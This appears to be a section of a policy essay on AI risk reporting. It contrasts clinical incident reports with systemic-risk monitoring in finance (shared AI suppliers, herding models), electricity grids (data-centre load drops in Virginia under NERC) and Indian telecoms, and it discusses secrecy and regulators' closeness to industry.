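Nurses see whether anyone had time to carry out advice and what they had to skip to do so, while doctors mostly judge whether the advice is correct. *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* reports what 14 nurses said about AI and missed nursing care, which is necessary care that nurses delay or leave out. Twelve thought AI could help reduce it, for instance by sending alerts or automating routine tasks. One described an infusion pump that had detected a wrong dose and stopped it. These are impressions from a small group, and some concern ordinary safety software, but they include benefits that a list of harms would leave out.

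Surveys can also record nurses' doubts about AI without explaining them. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* cites research in which 62% of nurses were unsure whether to trust AI recommendations. A manager might respond with training, but the nurses in the triage example have good reason for doubt because they know that some of the blood pressures used to calculate the score are guesses.

Their problem fits the clinical form well:

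- **Patient group:** emergency patients whose blood pressure nobody has had time to measure
- **Intended use:** ranking patients by urgency
- **Point in care:** arrival
- **Kind of error:** an invented reading that the software treats as real
- **Severity:** someone with internal bleeding could wait too long
- **Chance of detection:** low, because the record looks complete
- **Number of uses:** unknown, but the hospital could count how often "120/80" appears on busy nights and compare that with quiet ones

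Nurses could report problems with AI software before it harms anyone. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nursing, suggests that hospitals count these near misses every quarter and measure how long the problems take to fix.

Patients know what happened after a conversation with a chatbot ended. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (October 2026) examines real conversations from four countries in the Global South. An AI model scored ChatGPT's replies for the likelihood and severity of harm and for their safeguards. A researcher then read a sample and found a specific fault in all 128 conversations that the model had labelled high-risk. But a transcript doesn't show whether the person took the advice, saw a doctor or got worse.

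Patients also object to things that a doctor's rating of medical harm leaves out. In *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024), participants wanted to know how their doctors used AI and expected them to correct its errors. If a doctor copies a correct answer from a chatbot without telling the patient, the *NOHARM* scale records no harm, but the patient may feel deceived.

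Patients are less reliable judges of whether the advice was right. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 non-experts could not reliably tell AI's medical answers from doctors', and they trusted inaccurate answers. Hospitals should still ask patients what the chatbot told them and what they did next, but clinicians should judge the advice.

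### Single cases and professional turf

A doctor who reviews one case at a time can miss a harm that appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients, so the error is obvious only across the whole group.

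Clinicians can also underestimate harm to people outside the case. Most reviewers in the study by Farrow and colleagues thought an unnecessary trip to hospital was unlikely to harm the patient. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, 50 of them seriously ill, and a model performs as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the invented patients. It would miss about one serious case and escalate about 263 harmless ones. Each escalation might look like a sensible precaution, but together they could fill the emergency department and delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. *NOHARM* would not count that delay, because its raters considered only medical harm to the patient in the case.

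There is also a good argument for involving other health specialists. Epidemiologists study patterns across populations, and hospital managers know how many patients are waiting for care.

Doctors may also exaggerate risks that threaten their position. One doctor who evaluated AI diagnoses for *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) worried that a chatbot's advice could create "discord between me and my patient". That could reflect concern for a misled patient or irritation at being contradicted. *NOHARM* is some evidence against a general bias, since its team was largely doctors and reported that many AI systems outscored doctors. But several of its authors have consulted for Google or other technology companies, so they could also be biased in favor of AI.

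One safeguard is to add an eighth field to the report, stating what would have happened without the AI. For the woman with skin cancer, a specialist might have given the correct answer two days later, well before her next dose. In a clinic with no specialist, a doctor who had never seen such a reaction might have had to guess.

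## What finance and energy specialists add to risk reporting

A hospital can complete every field of a clinical safety report and still miss a risk that it shares with other hospitals. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same chatbot, and each plans to phone a national advice line if it goes offline. The plan would work if one hospital lost the chatbot, but if all 200 lost it on the same morning, most of their doctors would find the line engaged.

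Bank supervisors and grid engineers look for failures in which each organisation acts sensibly but the system they belong to still breaks down. General lists of AI risks give them little help. Most entries describe what one AI system does to its users or other people it affects, and editors of the AI Incident Database look for a particular system and a particular victim. Neither approach shows how many organisations depend on the same supplier or would react the same way at the same time.

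### How trouble spreads between financial firms

Few banks have the money and specialist staff to build a large AI model, so most rent one, often through a cloud provider, and many rent from the same few companies. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites British surveys in which outside companies supplied 33% of financial firms' AI applications in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, considers this dependence one of the main ways AI could threaten the financial system.

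Suppose four banks rent the same model, and each needs 100 units of computing capacity. Each has a backup contract with the same rival supplier, which has 150 units to spare. If a supervisor asks one bank to test its backup, the test succeeds. But if the main supplier fails, all four banks ask the rival for a total of 400 units at once, and most of their work stops.

Similar models can also make markets less stable. Ten funds might own the same shares, with each fund's sales pushing the price down by another half a percentage point. If their models have different triggers, a 2% fall might lead only one fund to sell, and the fall would stop at 2.5%. If all ten models sell at 2%, the fall reaches 7%. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may then have to sell too, because their lenders want more collateral.

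Investors can rush to sell the same assets without AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, some hedge funds sold positions that many of them shared, and hedge funds cut their borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. The market coped, but the episode shows why supervisors find it hard to say how much AI adds to an old problem.

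AI could also speed up a bank run. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion in deposits and can raise £2 billion in cash by the evening. A fake video of its chief executive admitting to huge losses persuades customers to withdraw a quarter of their money through their phones that day. The bank is £500 million short, although the losses never happened. If customers also had AI agents that moved savings at the first bad news, the bank would have even less time to publish a denial.

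A bank that lets AI agents make payments may save on staff, while customers and other banks bear part of any increase in fraud. The Bank of England warns that firms may not consider these costs when deciding whether to use such agents. This is another example of Wolff's negative externality, with the bank as the party that decides and benefits.

Supervisors may not be able to inspect the company where a problem starts. They can demand documents from a bank, but the bank knows only what its supplier tells it, and the supplier may depend on another company, possibly abroad, with which the bank has no contract. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

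British law lets the authorities oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Members of Parliament wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under this law by the end of 2026. On 1 April, Breeden (2026) told them in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury had not yet designated any company and was still gathering evidence.

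### What supervisors can measure

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI, and 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation responded. Most collected data on how many firms used AI, but far fewer had data on the risks. The board suggested indicators for each risk and described the obstacles to monitoring.

| Danger | Suggested indicator | Gap |
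|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Number of critical AI services that rely on one provider | Few authorities assess which services are critical, and they tend to accept firms' own judgement |
| Similar trading decisions | Number of firms using each popular model | Nobody has a direct measure of how the models interact |
| Cyberattacks | Number of AI-related attacks on financial firms | AI incidents are hard to pick out of general incident records |
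| Faulty models and weak oversight | Problems that supervisors find in firms' AI models | A language model's answers are harder to check than a numerical forecast |

Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often, so a bank could change its AI supplier twice between surveys without any supervisor noticing. Firms also classify models differently. When banks buy a model and adapt it, some may report it as external and others as their own. A supervisor adding up the answers would therefore underestimate how many banks share a supplier.

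The board includes the OECD's incident monitor among its examples of public sources on AI-related cyberattacks. A supervisor who used it would be relying on news reports, as most others who compile such lists do. The board suggested even less for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and it found specific indicators hard to identify. Bank supervisors would need help from AI specialists to identify them.

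Evidence that AI already moves markets is thin. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price swings changed when ChatGPT went offline. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for an outage to affect the market, but it does not show that ChatGPT led them to buy or sell the same things.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, reviewed newer evidence on four areas it had set out a year earlier in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025): decisions by banks and insurers, trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. It found little sign that firms were using advanced AI to approve loans, price insurance or make core investment decisions. One reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable for such work.

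The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. By November it was warning that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The warning was about agents at different firms responding to similar information, as the ten funds do.

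### "Systemic risk" in two fields

Bank supervisors consider a risk systemic if trouble at one firm or supplier could disrupt many others or the whole financial system, so they ask who depends on whom. A developer assessing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act instead asks what its own general-purpose model could do.

The two meanings of "systemic risk" overlap only partly. If 15 of a country's 20 biggest lenders used the same simple credit-scoring formula, its failure could stop most lending. The Act's rules on systemic risk would not apply, because the formula is not a general-purpose model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act even if no bank has ever used it. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a country's payments could be systemic in both senses.

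Anyone who merges risk lists by matching words could therefore make a serious mistake. A developer may truthfully report that it has assessed its model's systemic risks without having counted the banks that would stop working if the model went offline.

### A finance entry, rewritten

A general list of AI risks might put the failure of a bank's AI under "lack of capability or robustness", one of the MIT repository's 24 categories. Banks already know that AI can break down, so this category gives them no new information. The table shows what a bank supervisor could add, using an invented case in which many banks rely on the same AI to check payments for fraud.

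| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The fraud check stops at many banks at once, and they hold back large payments |
| Exposure | 12 of the 20 largest banks use one supplier, and nine of them have the same backup |
| Threshold | Two hours on a working day, after which house purchases miss the deadline for same-day payment |
| Near misses | Outages of 40 minutes in March and 95 minutes in August |
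| Who must be told | Each bank's supervisor, the central bank, and every other bank with the same supplier or backup |

The August outage was a 90-minute annoyance at any one bank, but the entry shows that it came within 25 minutes of stopping house purchases across the country, and that the backup would probably have failed too. With this detail, the central bank could ask some of the nine banks to find a different backup before the next outage, which it couldn't do if the entry gave only the kind of failure.

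Near misses are the hardest to collect data on, because a bank may not report a 40-minute outage that cost it nothing. The Financial Stability Board has published a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents, which could help share this information across borders once banks report it.

### AI as a load and AI in the control room

Electricity companies use AI to help run the grid, for example by forecasting the next day's demand. Engineers can find a model's mistakes by comparing each forecast with actual demand. AI also adds to the load on the grid, because data centres use large amounts of electricity to train and run models. That load can endanger the grid even if the models make no mistakes.

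These risks need different records. If the forecast was wrong, the engineer needs the model's inputs and a note of who overrode it. If a data centre suddenly stopped drawing power, she needs measurements of voltage at the connection, taken many times a second. The best-documented cases so far are sudden drops in data centres' power use.

### Virginia, 10 July 2024

At about seven in the evening, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. As designed, equipment on the line cut the power, waited briefly and switched it back on, since many faults clear themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to restore power caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six short circuits in 82 seconds. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability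 standards for the continent's main power grids.

Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level. Computers and their cooling equipment can't tolerate that, so data centres switch to batteries until the voltage recovers. Many also count the dips, and in a typical set-up, three within a minute move the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

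A sudden loss of customers can cause problems for a power grid because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand drops suddenly, generators have less to push against, so they speed up and raise the frequency of the current. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or make other machines disconnect to protect themselves. Grid planners had long prepared for a big power station to fail, but not for this much demand to disappear at once.

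Nothing broke that evening, and the event was at most a near miss, useful mainly as a warning. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, barely above the normal 60, and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage.

To the data centres, it hardly looked like an event because their backup systems had worked. POWER Magazine points out that a data centre's own log doesn't show the grid's troubles as a problem, and blames this for the industry's slow response. The grid's records were also incomplete, showing that demand had vanished but not why. NERC learned about the counting of dips only by talking to data centre owners.

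PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, again lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand in a similar event in February 2025. Its largest such event came on 22 July 2026, when it lost about 3,800 megawatts after another line failed. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected when the line failed. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand fell by slightly less than the two figures combined. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30.

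Grid engineers recognised the pattern from wind and solar farms. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, noted that the farms' electronics had once disconnected too readily during minor disturbances, and that PJM had agreed voluntary guidelines for this equipment in 2019. Someone who knew only about AI would have had no reason to make that comparison.

AI's contribution is uncertain. NERC attributes all of the demand lost in 2024 to data centres, but data centres do much besides AI, and NERC mentions similar incidents involving cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites. AI specialists have also raised the subject. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* describes a paper in which scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that swings in AI's power use could "cause physical damage" to the grid. Their employers build or use data centres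 and the chips in them, which gave them a reason to study the problem.

### What NERC has required since

NERC's standards bind the companies that run the grid but did not cover data centres in 2024, so NERC first responded by asking grid companies for information and recommending good practice. It found that most of these companies lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centres.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It sets out seven actions for grid companies. Among other things, they should find out at what voltage each data centre disconnects, work out what would happen if many disconnected at once, install devices that record disturbances, and set up direct communication with the sites. They should also review a site again if its owner converts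 it, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

The companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report by 3 August on what they had done. They did not have to carry out the actions, and NERC said it would not penalise those that didn't. Still, the duty to answer gives NERC replies from companies where nothing has gone wrong yet, which no incident database has.

Regulators are preparing binding rules for large computing sites. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposed adding these sites as a new category of company subject to its standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards passed their final ballot in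 October. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the commission in November.

This first set will not specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate before disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027, three years after the event that showed the need for it.

### An energy entry, rewritten

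The problem in the Virginia event of 10 July was that data centres abruptly stopped using electricity. Someone sorting the event into the MIT repository would probably choose environmental harm, because that category covers AI's electricity use. But the category is about using too much power, and a company that cut its emissions to zero could still cause the same problem.

The AI Incident Database would probably reject the event because nobody could name the AI system involved and nobody was harmed. The OECD's monitor accepts hazards, including threats to critical infrastructure, so it might include the event if the news reports mentioned AI. Most of the following entry comes from NERC and PJM.

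| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Many data centres leave the grid at once after a routine fault |
| Exposure | At least 3,800 megawatts in northern Virginia, nearly 4% of PJM's demand at the time |
| Threshold | For a typical site, three voltage dips in a minute; for the grid, the largest sudden loss that studies show it can absorb |
| Near misses | About 1,500 megawatts in July 2024, 1,500 in February 2025 and 3,800 in July 2026 |
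| Who must be told | The grid operator, the owner of the line, nearby power stations, and the data centres |

If the line's equipment had waited more than a minute before trying a second time to switch the line back on, the typical counter would not have reached three, and much of the demand might have stayed on the grid. The data centres could also have changed their counters. NERC now advises grid companies to consider the effect on data centres when they time these attempts. A heading such as "environmental harm" would have led a company to buy cleaner power, which would not have kept the demand on the grid.

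### A reporting law for Indian telecoms

Telephone networks are another connected system, and in most countries nobody has to report an AI failure in them unless the failure involves a cyberattack or a data breach. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) find this gap in Indian law and propose requiring operators to report high-risk AI failures in a standard form to an existing government body. Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications.

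Agarwal and Nene's definition of an incident covers disruption or degradation of service, misuse of the network, harm to people, property or the environment, and "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes" in automated processes. An AI spam filter that blocks genuine messages could count, as could software that gives some districts a worse connection. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, under which a disruption to critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" before a provider has to report it on that ground. The loss of demand in Virginia was over within hours, so an equivalent failure by an AI system controlling the grid would not meet that test.

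NERC's rules use numbers, so a company can tell whether they apply, but they cover only one kind of danger. The Indian proposal's definition is broader, but it includes unpredictable outcomes, which almost any AI system produces occasionally. An operator that reported them all would overwhelm the regulator. The proposal would work better with thresholds like those in the energy entry, such as the number of customers who lost service and for how long.

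Agarwal and Nene also have little direct evidence of how often such failures happen, because operators rarely disclose them. They rely mainly on industry warnings and research on how network software behaves. The lack of evidence is a reason to require reports, but it also leaves the benefits of doing so unproven.

Reporting by sector has an advantage for countries without a general AI law, because the regulator, the legal powers and the engineers who can understand a report already exist. But a fault in one company's AI model might reach the telecoms regulator, the central bank and the grid operator as three unrelated reports, so somebody would have to compare them.

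### Secrecy and closeness to industry

Financial and energy companies have better reasons for secrecy than most. If a supervisor announced that a bank could not make payments without a supplier that was failing, customers might rush to withdraw their money. A map of the power lines whose failure would disconnect the most data centres would help a saboteur. NERC therefore shares the replies to its alert only in combined, anonymous form, and only slightly more than half of the financial supervisors that collect data on AI publish even a summary.

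A list of risks can leave out most of the secret details. NERC's review of the Virginia event doesn't name the state or any data centre or power line, but it explains how the dips, the counters and the automatic switching combined. An engineer in another country could check her own grid for the same fault. Supervisors could publish more accounts like this, after a delay if necessary. NERC published its review six months after the event.

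A supervisor's closeness to industry is a harder problem. The Bank of England held three discussions about AI with regulated firms in late 2025 and two more with risk officers from some of the largest firms. It also set up a consortium with the Financial Conduct Authority to hear from industry and other experts. Breeden defends the Bank's flexible approach partly by saying that industry has "specifically welcomed" it. Supervisors have to talk to banks because nobody else knows how banks use AI. But banks are unlikely to volunteer that they should stop doing something profitable, and their approval is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough.

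In energy, the choice of threshold deserves the same suspicion. NERC's draft criteria in the spring covered computing sites of 20 megawatts or more. The standards that passed in October start at 50 megawatts, and at a higher connection voltage. There may be good engineering reasons for the change, since small sites matter less individually. But a rule that applies to each site separately can miss the large combined drops in demand that worried grid engineers. Fifty sites of 30 megawatts each could drop 1,500 megawatts between them, and none would be covered.

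### Households outside the stability report

Both fields also have narrow mandates. The Financial Policy Committee asks whether the financial system can keep serving households and businesses. If a large bank's faulty AI model overcharged five million customers by £20 each, the bank could easily repay the £100 million. The customers could complain to the consumer regulator, but the error would not belong in a stability report.

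NERC is responsible for keeping the grid working. When data centres in Virginia moved to backup power, people living next to them may have had hours of noise and exhaust, because backup generators usually burn diesel. NERC's review does not discuss this. It also would not be NERC's job to ask who pays for new power lines to the data centres, though that could matter more to a household than a grid frequency of 60.047 hertz.

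The people consulted reflect these mandates. The outside groups that the Financial Stability Board names in its report are financial firms, academics and AI providers. The report suggests that supervisors study customers' complaints for early signs of AI fraud, which would let customers supply evidence but gives them no say in which dangers the board monitors. A consumer organisation in these consultations might have asked what happens to a person whom a shared model rejects.

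That question matters because a shared model can harm individuals even if it never goes offline. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one reliable applicant in ten. If they err independently, all three will refuse only one reliable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and the same data, all three will refuse one in ten, and those applicants will have nowhere else to borrow. If a supervisor kept a register of which lenders use which model to help prevent a crash, it would also show a consumer organisation where to look for these applicants.
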